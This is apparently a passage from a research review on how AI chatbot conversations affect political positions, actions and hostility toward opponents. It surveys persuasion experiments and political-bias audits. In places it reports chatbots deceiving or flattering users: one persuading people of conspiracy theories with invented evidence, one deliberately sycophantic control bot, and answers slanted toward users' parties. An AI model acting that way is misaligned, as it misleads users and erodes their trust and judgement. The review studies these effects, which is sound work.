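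Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced animosity, but only six reduced support for undemocratic practices and five reduced support for partisan violence. The researchers correlated the treatments' effects on animosity with their effects on each of the other outcomes. A high correlation means that the treatments that reduced animosity most also tended to improve the other outcome most.

| Other outcome | Correlation with the effect on animosity |
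|---|---|
| Distrust of people in general | 0.73 |
| Social distance from the other party's supporters | 0.71 |
| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | 0.60 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates from one's own party | 0.56 |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | 0.45 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 0.25 |
| Support for partisan violence | −0.02 |

People who work on polarization had forecast different results. The 98 academics' forecasts implied a correlation of 0.46 for both undemocratic practices and violence, and the 51 practitioners' forecasts implied about 0.5.

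Some treatments improved one outcome and worsened another. Telling participants that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of conflict reduced animosity by 10.2 points, one of the largest effects in the study, but slightly increased support for undemocratic practices. A video about democratic collapse in other countries reduced support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but increased support for violence by 2.3. An evaluator who measured only warmth would have ranked the first treatment among the best and missed the increase in support for undemocratic practices.

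The correlation of 0.56 for undemocratic candidates is the strongest evidence for the usual assumption. Voelkel and colleagues suggest that hostility matters more in a vote because rejecting your own side's candidate may help the other side win. Only the four treatments with the largest effects on animosity significantly reduced support for undemocratic candidates. A 2023 study by some of the same researchers found no such effect, possibly because its treatments reduced animosity by less.

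These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 25 treatments. The 0.25 correlation with undemocratic practices has an approximate 95% interval of −0.16 to 0.59, so a moderate link remains possible. Support for violence averaged only 10.8 out of 100 in the control group, which left little room for a reduction. A treatment can also affect two outcomes separately. For example, a video that makes strangers seem likeable might increase both warmth and general trust without one causing the other.

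### Whether the United States is a special case

Nearly all of this evidence comes from American partisans, and the results may differ elsewhere. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment that Lars Erik Berntzen and colleagues ran in nine democracies. They told a third of the participants that research shows people on opposing political sides have a lot in common, and asked them to name at least three similarities. This raised warmth toward supporters of the least-liked party by 3 to 10 points in six of the countries.

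Across all nine countries, participants who did the exercise were less willing to discriminate against opponents and more supportive of opponents' right to take part in elections. Support for aggression did not change. Berntzen concludes that polarization is dangerous and that null results from American studies have misled researchers about the rest of the world.

The second conclusion is better supported than the first. Listing similarities could remind people that their opponents are ordinary citizens, and so make them more willing to grant those opponents their rights without changing how they feel about them. The effects on democratic attitudes also varied a lot between countries, and several went in the wrong direction in Italy. In the United States, the exercise raised warmth by only about 3 points, which was not clearly distinguishable from zero, so the lack of further effects there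 is weak evidence about whether warmth matters. Still, an evaluator in Poland or Britain shouldn't assume that the American null results apply.

### What counts as a large change in warmth

These experiments also give a sense of scale for chatbot results. The table includes Kim and colleagues' chatbot experiment for comparison.

| Experiment | Increase in warmth | What remained later |
|---|---|---|
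| Voelkel and colleagues, average of 25 treatments | 5 points | About a third after two weeks, among retested treatments |
| Kim and colleagues, chatbot from the other party that agreed | 4.3 points | No significant difference after at least four weeks |
| Santoro and Broockman, perfect-day conversation | 9 points | Nothing after three months |
| Berntzen and colleagues, listing similarities | 3 to 10 points in six countries | Not measured |

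Brief treatments in the United States typically have an effect of about 5 points, and 10 is close to the most that any has achieved. The largest effect in the megastudy, 10.5 points on the combined measure of animosity, came from a video of British people bonding despite political disagreements. A chatbot that quizzed participants on where the two parties stand and corrected their guesses had an effect of 3.3 points. That chatbot may not have been built on a language model, so its result is only a loose guide to what an AI assistant could do.

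Researchers often express such effects in years of rising hostility, which makes small effects sound large. American partisans became colder toward each other by about 0.6 points a year between 1978 and 2016, so 5 points equals roughly eight years of that trend. Given the spread of animosity scores in the megastudy's control group, however, 5 points is a *d* of only about 0.24. More importantly, the national trend lasted for decades, while most of these effects faded within weeks.

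If the megastudy's rate of decay applied to Ruth, a conversation that raised her warmth from 30 to 40 would leave her at about 33 two weeks later. That rate is an average, and results varied somewhat by treatment. Six of the ten treatments retested for animosity still had a significant effect. People can return to a chatbot every day, unlike a one-off video, and repeated conversations might produce more lasting changes. But that needs its own evidence, and it would be a mistake to estimate the combined effect by multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations.

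### Hostility as a harm in itself

Someone could accept every null result on democratic norms and still object to an assistant making people despise each other. Being despised is unpleasant, and so is losing a friend or cutting short a family dinner over politics. If a chatbot makes a user contemptuous of her Republican neighbour, he may notice it in how she talks to him long before it affects her views on elections.

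A low warmth score could matter even if a person remains polite, because the experiments give some reason to think that warmth matters for personal relations. In the megastudy, warmth, social distance and generosity tended to improve together. Broockman and colleagues also found that warmer feelings made people more comfortable with the other party's supporters, though that result rests on what people said they would feel. This evidence is a good enough reason to measure warmth, but it doesn't justify telling the public that a chatbot which raises warmth by 5 points has made democracy safer.

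## What AI persuasion experiments record

The largest experiments on AI persuasion mostly measure people's positions on issues, so they provide good evidence about opinion change but weak evidence about hostility. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025) draws on 76,977 responses from UK adults on 707 political issues. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used similar questions in most of the 18,978 conversations with which they compared chatbots and skilled human persuaders. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared chatbots with campaign videos on American policy questions.

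Other researchers measured different outcomes. During elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues asked people which candidate they preferred (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured belief in conspiracy theories (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*). Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) counted signatures on real petitions (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*).

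| Experiments | Main outcomes | When measured | Comparison group | Feelings toward opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | Agreement with a statement on a UK issue, 0–100 | Before, right after, and a month later in one study | No persuasive conversation | Not in the main results |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Average of three 0–100 questions on a UK policy; share of £1 donated | Before (attitudes), right after, and about 5 to 10 months later | Chat about a non-political topic | Not in the main results |
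| Chen and colleagues | Agreement with US policies, five-point scale | Right after, and five weeks later in one study | Placebo, such as an unrelated video | Not in the main results |
| Lin and colleagues | Preference between two candidates, 0–100; likelihood of voting; vote choice | Before, right after, and over a month later in the US | Chatbot arguing for the rival | Parties (US, Canada); candidates' voters (Poland) |
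| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory, 0–100; willingness to share a post about it | Before, right after, and after a correction | Chatbot arguing the opposite | Not in the main results |
| Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues | Signing a petition; donating; support for the petition, seven-point scale | Before (support) and right after | Chat about a non-political topic | Not in the main results |

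The last column says "main results" because a supplement can contain further questions. Lin and colleagues, for instance, report ratings of parties and voters in regression tables in a 91-page supplement. The next section covers other experiments that measured both positions and hostility.

### Agreement with a policy

In the *Science* experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement, talked for about nine minutes with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statement again. The effect is the signed shift toward the chatbot's position, relative to the control group. It was roughly 10 points for leading models. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

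Chatbots were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. That instruction shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. It also made some models less accurate. In fact-checks, 62% of one GPT-4o version's claims were rated accurate under the fact-heavy instruction, compared with 78% under the others. A ten-point rise in agreement is therefore not enough to tell whether the chatbot informed people or misled them.

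These rankings compare persuasion methods only by their effect on agreement. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judgement and exchanges personal stories, did worse on that measure than the plain instruction. It might do better on warmth, since it involves taking another person's experience seriously, but a developer who chose methods by their effect on agreement would discard it.

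The opposite mistake, overlooking an increase in hostility, is more worrying. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This added 2.3 points to the effect of the open-source models. Suppose a reply disparaging Republicans would move Ruth half a point further than a polite one. A system that selects replies only for agreement would send the disparaging reply, and an evaluation that measured only agreement would record an improvement. There is no evidence that this happened in the experiments, but an evaluator would need a hostility measure to rule it out.

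The comparison with skilled humans suggests that chatbots are more persuasive because they supply more facts. Chatbots moved attitudes by 13.9 points on average, compared with 4.7 for random online workers and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then coached the debaters, who reached 9.7, and limited some chatbots to messages of human length sent at human speed. The limited chatbots made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Most of the chatbots' effect was temporary, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later.

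Of the participants who initially opposed the chatbot's position, 48% ended up supporting it. They would be a good group for testing the policy account of partisan dislike, which predicts that they should also feel warmer toward the side they have joined. Participants rated how well their conversation partner understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation, but someone could enjoy talking to a chatbot and still come away thinking less of Republicans, so these ratings don't measure feelings toward either party.

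Chen and colleagues found effects of similar size in the United States. Participants discussed whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The conversation raised support for pro-immigrant policies by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A three-minute video of a teacher had almost the same effect, and more than half of each effect remained after five weeks.

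The chatbot had instructions to build rapport and show compassion, so some participants may have become more generous because they felt warmer toward immigrants. Others may simply have accepted an argument about education. The policy questions can't distinguish these explanations, and they don't measure how participants felt about Americans on the other side of the immigration debate.

### Belief in a conspiracy theory

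Costello and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against it. The ordinary version had similar effects. Telling it to use only accurate information cut the effect of promoting a theory to 4.6 points but left the effect of debunking at 11.0 points.

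Belief in a conspiracy theory is partly a judgement of people, because the theory accuses someone of secret wrongdoing. One participant was unsure whether "the government spreads chemtrails to control behavior". Her confidence rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and fell to 10 after a second conversation corrected it. At 99, she is unlikely to have thought well of the officials she held responsible. But officials are a different outgroup from the supporters of another party, and she may have felt no hostility toward neighbours who dismissed the theory.

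Participants who heard the case for their theory also rated the chatbot as more collaborative than did those who heard the case against it, and in the first experiment their trust in AI rose more. An evaluator who used either rating as a sign of a healthy conversation would have preferred the chatbot that spread false beliefs.

### Why candidate preference is a hybrid

In the US experiment by Lin and colleagues, participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly Donald Trump). They then had a three-round conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. People who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot ended up about 3 points closer to Trump than people who talked with the pro-Harris one. Roughly a third of the immediate change remained more than a month later.

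Suppose Ruth answers 10 before talking with the pro-Trump chatbot and 16 afterwards. The chatbot may have persuaded her that Trump's tax policy would help her family, or it may have made Trump seem more decisive or Harris less honest without changing her view on any policy. Any of these three changes could produce the 16, and none is a change in hostility toward voters. Ruth could move to 16 and still despise Trump's supporters, or stay at 10 and come to like them.

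The experiment gives some reason to think that the chatbots could persuade people without discussing policy. Half the participants discussed a policy issue and half discussed a personal characteristic, such as integrity or charisma. Excluding participants who failed an attention check, the gap between the two chatbots' effects was about 3.8 points for policy and 2.2 points for personal characteristics. These gaps were not significantly different from each other at the 5% level.

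Like the affective polarization score, a single scale for both candidates can't show whether Ruth came to like Trump more or Harris less. Separate ratings would show which, but they would still be ratings of politicians.

Likelihood of voting is a separate outcome from candidate preference. Each chatbot made its own candidate's supporters about 2.5 points more likely to say they would vote, with no detectable effect on the other candidate's supporters. A user could therefore become more politically active without changing her preference. One referee noted in the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* that the researchers had not measured real behaviour such as turnout or donations.

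### Feelings toward parties and voters

Lin and colleagues' supplement lets readers compare candidate preference with feelings. The table shows how far apart people ended up after talking with rival chatbots. The preference figures for Canada and Poland are the sum of the shifts that the two chatbots produced when they were free to use facts.

| Country | Gap in candidate preference | Gap in feelings |
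|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 points | Democrats 0.0, Republicans 0.3 (neither significant) |
| Canada | About 10 points | Liberals 2.2, Conservatives 3.9 |
| Poland | About 10 points | Rafał Trzaskowski's voters 5.1, Karol Nawrocki's voters 4.5 |

In Canada and Poland, participants' feelings moved in the same direction as their preferences, but at most about half as much. The Polish result is the most relevant to hostility because participants rated voters instead of parties. People who had heard the case for Nawrocki felt 4.5 points warmer toward his voters than people who had heard the case for Trzaskowski.

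That gap could exist without anyone having become less hostile, because the analysis pools both candidates' supporters. Nawrocki's supporters may have warmed to their own side, or Trzaskowski's supporters may have warmed to their opponents. The Canadian results help slightly in distinguishing these explanations. The gap in feelings toward the Conservatives was about 6.8 points among people who started one standard deviation colder than average toward the party, and 1.1 points among those who started one standard deviation warmer. Most of the difference therefore seems to have come from people who were likely to regard the Conservatives as opponents.

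Even so, the pro-Conservative chatbot may have reduced their hostility, or the pro-Liberal chatbot may have increased it. A third group that talked about something non-political would have shown which. The American study also lacked such a group. If talking about the election with either chatbot had made people 5 points colder toward both parties, the two groups' ratings would still have matched. The result is good evidence that the choice of chatbot made little difference to people's feelings toward the parties, but it doesn't show that the conversations left those feelings unchanged.

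The U.S. results also don't establish that Americans' feelings are unusually fixed. In Canada, the gap in feelings was between a quarter and two-fifths of the gap in preference. The same proportions in the United States would give a gap in feelings of only about 0.7 to 1.2 points, and the confidence intervals extend to roughly 1 point for Democrats and 1.2 for Republicans. The supplement is also inconsistent about whom participants rated. Its results tables refer to feelings toward Democrats and Republicans, but in its description of the procedure, participants rated Harris and Trump after the conversation.

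One comparison in the Polish data suggests that preference and feelings may respond to different things. When the researchers told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap in preference shrank from about 10 points to about 2. The estimated gap in feelings shrank less, from 5.1 to 2.9 points for Trzaskowski's voters and from 4.5 to 3.8 for Nawrocki's. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance, but a new experiment could test this directly.

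### Attitudes and actions

The petition experiments give the clearest evidence that one outcome can't be used as a measure of another. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues recruited 14,779 UK adults and assigned each response to one of eight petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the right of asylum seekers to work. A chatbot tried to persuade participants to sign, while the control group chatted about topics such as recycling. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate website.

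The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petitions by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also raised support for the petitions, by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. From these averages alone, attitudes and actions seem to change together.

The researchers then compared different versions of the chatbot to see whether the ones that raised support most also collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

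These correlations are imprecise because there were so few versions. The approximate 95% intervals run from −0.5 to 0.6 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second, so a fairly strong link remains possible. The eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

The results for fact-heavy instructions are more convincing. In the first experiment, these instructions raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but were no better at getting people to sign it. In the second, they were among the best strategies for raising support but the worst for collecting signatures. A developer who wanted to limit political influence and tested only attitudes would have considered this strategy among the most worrying, without seeing that it was the least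 effective at getting people to act.

Part of the explanation is that the two effects occurred in mostly different people. Support rose mainly among participants who had not already supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who had. If Ruth already fully agrees that asylum seekers should be allowed to work, a chatbot can get her to sign without changing her opinion. An evaluator measuring only opinion change would conclude the conversation had no effect.

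Costello and colleagues found a similar gap between what people believed and what they were willing to say in public. In their fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation. Debunking reduced the share who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promoting the theory raised that share by at most about 9 points with any of the four models, and the increase was not statistically significant. Three of the models had nevertheless raised belief substantially. Participants may have been more cautious about what they told others than about what they believed.

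Participants whose beliefs changed more still tended to change more in what they would share, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.41. But a moderate correlation across individuals is compatible with almost no correlation across versions of a chatbot, and an evaluator choosing between them needs the correlation across versions.

These experiments show that two outcomes can diverge even when both concern the same petition or theory, but none tests whether opinion change can serve as a proxy for hostility. Feelings toward opponents are less closely related to support for a petition than signing it is, so inferring them from support would be risky. One of the eight strategies told the chatbot to arouse empathy and moral outrage, and it raised the number of signatures. The signature count doesn't measure whether participants also became angry at people who opposed the petition.

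### Scoring the assistant's answers

In late 2025, OpenAI released an evaluation that grades its models' answers for signs of political bias, such as presenting opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. Anthropic released one that gives models matched requests from opposing political perspectives and compares the answers. Both are useful for finding unfair answers, but they score the assistant's text and don't measure changes in the people who read it.

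An audit by Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project looked at whether ChatGPT gives different political answers to different people. Shortly before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent each political question four times through the participant's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no information about which memory setting had produced it.

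In a preliminary analysis, turning memory on moved answers toward the participant's own party by a small amount, 0.10 standard deviations on average. ChatGPT told people outright how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasized. A few answers changed much more than the average. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy received an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3.

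Slant toward a user's own side resembles sycophancy, so it could plausibly make the user's positions more extreme. But a slant score can't be converted into a measure of opinion change or hostility. An answer describing both Senate candidates as corrupt could score 0, or balanced, yet leave Ruth colder toward both parties. An answer that favoured the Democrat on health policy but described the Republican respectfully would score as slanted, yet might not change how warmly she feels toward Republicans.

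To learn how slanted answers affect users, researchers have to measure the users as well as the answers, as an eight-week field experiment described later did. In the Princeton audit, participants reported their feelings toward each party at the start and read the answers before sharing them. Repeating the question at the end would not separate the effects of the two settings, because every participant received answers with memory on and with memory off. The researchers would have to assign some people to each setting and compare the two groups' positions and feelings afterwards.

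## Experiments that set out to change positions and also measured hostility

In three sets of experiments, chatbots argued with Americans about politics, and researchers then measured the participants' positions and their attitudes toward people who disagreed with them. Positions changed in all three sets. The effects on attitudes toward opponents were less predictable and seem to have depended on how the chatbot argued.

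### Persuasion without more respect

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments in May 2024, one about immigration (1,862 people) and one about teachers bringing their social and political views into the classroom (1,819 people). GPT-4 argued against the participant's initial position in one of four ways.

| Treatment | What GPT-4 did |
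|---|---|
| Generic message | Wrote one persuasive message |
| Targeted message | Wrote one message tailored to the participant's background and views |
| Direct persuasion | Argued with the participant over six turns |
| Motivational interview | Asked questions over six turns to draw out the participant's own reasons for changing their mind, without adding new arguments |

The control group either read a message about board games or chatted about them.

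Participants answered three policy questions on seven-point scales before and after. The immigration questions were about how many immigrants the country should admit, how much it should spend on border security, and whether it should be easier for businesses to sponsor visas. Afterwards, participants answered four questions about democratic reciprocity, the willingness to grant political opponents respect and a legitimate say. These questions came from an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), which included the statement "I respect the opinions of people who disagree with me on gun regulation".

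In the persuasion experiments, most treatments moved positions toward the chatbot's side by 0.05 to 0.08 on a two-unit scale, or about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The exception was the motivational interview on immigration, which had no significant effect. Neither tailoring the message nor turning it into a conversation clearly improved on the single generic message.

Reciprocity rose significantly in only two of the eight comparisons with the control group, both involving conversations about schools. Argyle and colleagues chart these estimates on an axis from −0.025 to 0.05, and those for attitude change on an axis from 0 to 0.10. The two outcomes may be in different units, so the charts are not a reliable guide to how many times weaker the effect on reciprocity was.

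In the two exceptions, participants may have become more respectful because the chatbot argued for respect, not because it changed their positions on the issue. GPT-4 often defended tolerance of diversity when it discussed schools. If a chatbot tells Ruth that children benefit from hearing many views, she might apply that idea to Republicans whether or not she changes her mind about teachers.

The results are also weaker evidence for reciprocity than for positions. Participants answered the reciprocity questions only once, which makes the estimates less precise. More than a quarter of them started out neutral, and for a neutral person it's unclear who "people who disagree with me" are. In the immigration experiment, a programming error gave all the neutral participants arguments for more immigration, though this doesn't seem to have affected the results much.

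Reciprocity is also different from warmth. Ruth could think Republicans deserve a fair hearing and still dislike them. Argyle and colleagues plausibly conclude that moderating people's attitudes does not necessarily reduce affective polarization, but they did not measure affective polarization.

The 2023 experiment found the opposite pattern. Argyle and colleagues paired 1,574 people for online chats with someone who disagreed with them about gun regulation. In some pairs, GPT-3 suggested ways for one person to rephrase messages before sending them, by restating the partner's point, acknowledging the partner's view or being more polite. Reciprocity improved, particularly among the partners of people who had this help, but views on gun policy did not change. Each outcome has therefore changed without a matching change in the other, although this experiment studied chats between two people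 rather than conversations with a chatbot.

### A chatbot that argued for the middle

Most persuasion experiments push people toward one side. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) instead tested a chatbot that argued for the midpoint of the opinion scale. In December 2024, 811 participants rated how much the next US administration should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). The midpoint, 4, meant keeping support at its current level. Walter treated 4 as the "unpolarized" answer, which is debatable, and excluded everyone who chose it at the start.

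Participants then talked for six minutes with GPT-4o, which told them that the current level of support was best. For example, it told people who wanted less support that a stable Europe is good for American trade, and people who wanted more that escalation could provoke a nuclear power.

Walter had planned three measures of polarization in advance, and all three showed a reduction:

- The average distance from the midpoint fell by 0.39 points relative to the control group (95% confidence interval roughly 0.26 to 0.52).
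- The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank from 1.86 to 1.58 points. In the control group, it went from 1.80 to 1.84.
- The distribution of answers after the conversation differed significantly between the two groups.

Most participants who talked with the persuasive chatbot (62%) gave the same answer as before. About 33% ended up closer to the midpoint, compared with 9% of the control group. The effect on distance was still significant about a month later, when about 70% of the original participants took a follow-up survey that Walter disguised as an unrelated study.

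The results for attitudes toward opponents were mixed. Walter asked three questions, each with answers from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | What participants rated | Difference from the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling | How much they liked or disliked people with a very different opinion on Ukraine | Not significant |
| Moral similarity | Whether such people had the same moral values as they did | Not significant |
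| Understanding | How well they could understand someone with an entirely different opinion | Higher |

The first two results don't rule out a small change in feelings. With about 400 people in each group, a comparison of averages has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 24, which is typical of such questions, that difference is nearly 5 points, about the average effect of Voelkel and colleagues' treatments. Walter's experiment is decent evidence against a large change in feelings, but it could easily have missed a change of 2 or 3 points.

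### The "neutral" control chatbot

The control group also discussed Ukraine, but with a sycophantic chatbot, which Walter describes as neutral. Walter instructed it to make participants "feel validated in their opinions and leave the conversation with stronger confidence", to supply facts that supported their position, and to avoid anything that might make them reconsider.

The effect of 0.39 is therefore the difference between a chatbot that argued for the midpoint and one that argued for what the participant already thought. This comparison probably matters little for the result on positions, because 84% of the control group gave the same answer before and after, and the few who moved were about as likely to move in either direction. It matters more for the result on certainty, because the control chatbot was trying to make people surer of their opinion, which Rathje and colleagues found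 sycophantic chatbots can do. Participants who talked with the persuasive chatbot ended up slightly less sure than that control group.

The control group, which talked to a validating chatbot, is a bigger problem for the hostility results. The chatbot could have put people in a good mood and made them more generous toward everyone, or made them colder toward the other side by giving them more reasons to think it was wrong. If the persuasive chatbot had changed feelings by a similar amount in the same direction, Walter's comparison would have shown no difference. A control group that talked about something non-political would have helped, but Walter decided against one because it would have made it harder to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of thinking about Ukraine at all.

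### Whether understanding is a feeling

The rise in understanding is the only sign in this experiment that attitudes toward opponents improved, and it is ambiguous. "I can understand someone who thinks that" might mean "I sympathise with them" or only "I know their reasons". The persuasive chatbot had just spent six minutes giving people reasons to doubt their own position, so a higher score could mean only that they had learned some arguments.

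People can understand someone's reasons and still despise that person. Ruth might come to understand that a senator opposes aid to Ukraine to win votes, and like him less as a result. People can also be fond of a relative whose politics baffle them.

Walter's second experiment gives some evidence that understanding opponents and feeling hostile toward them are separate. After participants talked with a chatbot about immigration, their warmth toward opponents and their sense of sharing moral values with them rose slightly, while their reported understanding fell slightly. Only the change in perceived shared values was statistically significant, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Evaluators should still report understanding separately and not count a gain in it as a reduction in hostility.

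### The same arguments from a chatbot, a person and a page

That second experiment, in August 2025, compared three ways of delivering the same list of arguments about whether the United States should reduce immigration. Some participants talked with GPT-4o. Others chatted online with a person from the opposing side, who would earn a $1 bonus for moving them toward the midpoint. A third group only read the list. The table shows how much each group changed, and asterisks mark changes significant at the 5% level.

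| Change from before to after | Chatbot | Person | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the midpoint (7-point scale) | −0.14* | −0.10 | −0.24* |
| Feeling toward people with a very different opinion (0–100) | +2.5 | −2.7 | +0.7 |
| Perceived moral similarity (0–100) | +2.9* | −2.6 | +0.6 |
| Understanding (0–100) | −2.7 | −4.6* | −3.8* |

The experiment had no untreated group, so the changes within each column are hard to interpret. Because Walter again excluded everyone who started at the midpoint, part of the fall in distance may be regression toward the mean.

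Comparing the columns is more informative. The three groups did not differ significantly in how far they ended up from the midpoint. But feelings toward opponents improved after talking with the chatbot and worsened after talking with a person, a significant difference of about 5 points. These two groups also differed significantly in perceived moral similarity. The chatbot and text groups did not differ significantly on either measure.

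The comparison between human and chatbot partners is not entirely fair, so it does not by itself show that people are worse conversation partners. Before the conversation began, participants in the human condition knew they would be talking with a person, and their feelings toward opponents already differed from those of the other groups. Some of the later change could therefore be those feelings returning to normal. The human partners were also actual opponents with money at stake, so the conditions differed in much more than conversational style.

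Arguing for moderation apparently changed the paid persuaders too. The 275 who finished the experiment moved 0.12 points closer to the midpoint, but they reported less understanding of the other side and felt slightly colder toward it.

Participants also played a dictator game in which they could share $1 with someone who held the opposite opinion on immigration. Average gifts in the three groups ranged from 20 to 25 cents, with no significant differences. This comparison included 838 people, the sample size given in the study's abstract, though a few more answered the opinion questions. A second game, a prisoner's dilemma, produced no usable data because of a coding error.

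This null result is weak evidence of no effect. By Walter's calculation, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7.5 cents (0.27 standard deviations) or more. The average effect on giving in Voelkel and colleagues' megastudy was equivalent to only 4.4 cents out of a dollar, which this experiment would probably have missed. Everyone also received some version of the arguments, so all three groups could have become more or less generous by the same amount.

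### Blunt and receptive chatbots

Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, deliberately varied the chatbot's manner. They ran two experiments in early 2025, the first with 508 Democrats and Republicans and the second with 527 people chosen to resemble the US population in age, gender and race. Participants rated their positions on Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy on 11-point scales. They then explained their view on the issue they had rated most extremely, and a GPT-4o-mini chatbot replied.

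Three versions of the chatbot argued against the participant:

- The blunt chatbot avoided words and phrases that signal openness to another view, and used ones that signal the opposite.
- The receptive chatbot hedged its claims, acknowledged the participant's view and avoided flatly contradicting it.
- The listening chatbot did the same and also practised "active listening", mainly by ending its messages with questions.

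The control group had a pleasant chat about firefighters. The second experiment left out the version that was receptive but did not practise active listening.

To measure hostility, Hruschka and Appel asked participants to rate from 0 to 100 how warmly they felt toward "a person who would disagree with them" on the issue. Participants also rated how selfish, hypocritical, mean, open-minded, intelligent and empathetic such a person was.

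Arguing reduced extremity about equally whether the chatbot was blunt or a good listener. Across both experiments, the reduction relative to the control group was *d* = 0.28 for the blunt chatbot and 0.27 for the listening one. The latter is about 0.3 points on a distance scale from 0 to 5. The first experiment alone found no significant difference in extremity between the groups (p = 0.236), so the evidence is less consistent than the combined figures suggest. Regression toward the mean shouldn't explain the effect, because the researchers picked issues the same way for the control group.

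Feelings toward opponents depended much more on the chatbot's manner. Positive numbers in the table mean the first chatbot left people with more favourable feelings than the second.

| Comparison | Warmth (*d*) | Trait ratings (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Listening vs. firefighters, both experiments | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Listening vs. blunt, both experiments | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Receptive vs. firefighters, first experiment | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.21 (not significant) |
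| Receptive vs. blunt, first experiment | 0.55 | 0.33 |

These values compare changes in people's ratings, scaled by the spread of those changes. They are not directly comparable with a *d* based on the spread of the ratings themselves, so 0.55 should not be read as 13 points on the thermometer.

The receptive chatbot left people much warmer toward their opponents than the blunt chatbot did, but no warmer or colder than a chat about firefighters did. The obvious explanation is that the blunt chatbot made people colder and the receptive one did not. If the study had tested only the two political chatbots, its results could easily have been reported as evidence that a receptive AI reduces hostility.

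The listening chatbot did better than the control group on both measures, so it seems to have produced a real improvement. It's less clear whether the questions caused it. In the first experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the receptive chatbot's effect on warmth ran from −0.25 to 0.24, which includes the listening chatbot's combined estimate of 0.23. Hruschka and Appel dropped the receptive chatbot because they had seen no difference between the two chatbots' effects in the first experiment.

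Combined, the first two rows of the table suggest that the blunt chatbot lowered warmth by around 0.3 relative to the control group but barely changed trait ratings. If so, people felt colder toward those who disagreed with them without judging them to be more selfish or less intelligent. An evaluator who used only trait ratings might have missed this harm.

The experiments have other weaknesses. Hruschka and Appel measured everything immediately after the conversation, so the effects may have been brief. They also used a single model. Although the questions asked about a person, some participants may have imagined someone who talked like the chatbot. If so, their ratings would be a poor measure of how they felt toward their actual neighbours. Asking about a specific group, such as Republican voters, would be one way to check.

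### Argument and manner as separate causes

The experiments fit a simple account in which arguments mainly change positions and the manner of a conversation mainly changes feelings. In Hruschka and Appel's experiments, blunt and considerate arguments had almost the same effect on extremity but quite different effects on warmth. In Walter's second experiment, the same list of arguments led to similar positions whether a chatbot or a person delivered it, but feelings differed. When Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4 argue without explicit references to political groups, positions moved more consistently than respect for opponents. When GPT-3 made conversations more considerate without arguing for anything, respect improved but positions did not change.

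Suppose two chatbots give Ruth the same figures on overloaded immigration courts, and both move her from 70 to 58. One dismisses her view as naive. The other first acknowledges that she cares about people fleeing danger and asks what she would want the courts to do. If the account is right, she may feel colder toward people who want less immigration after the first conversation, and a little warmer toward them after the second.

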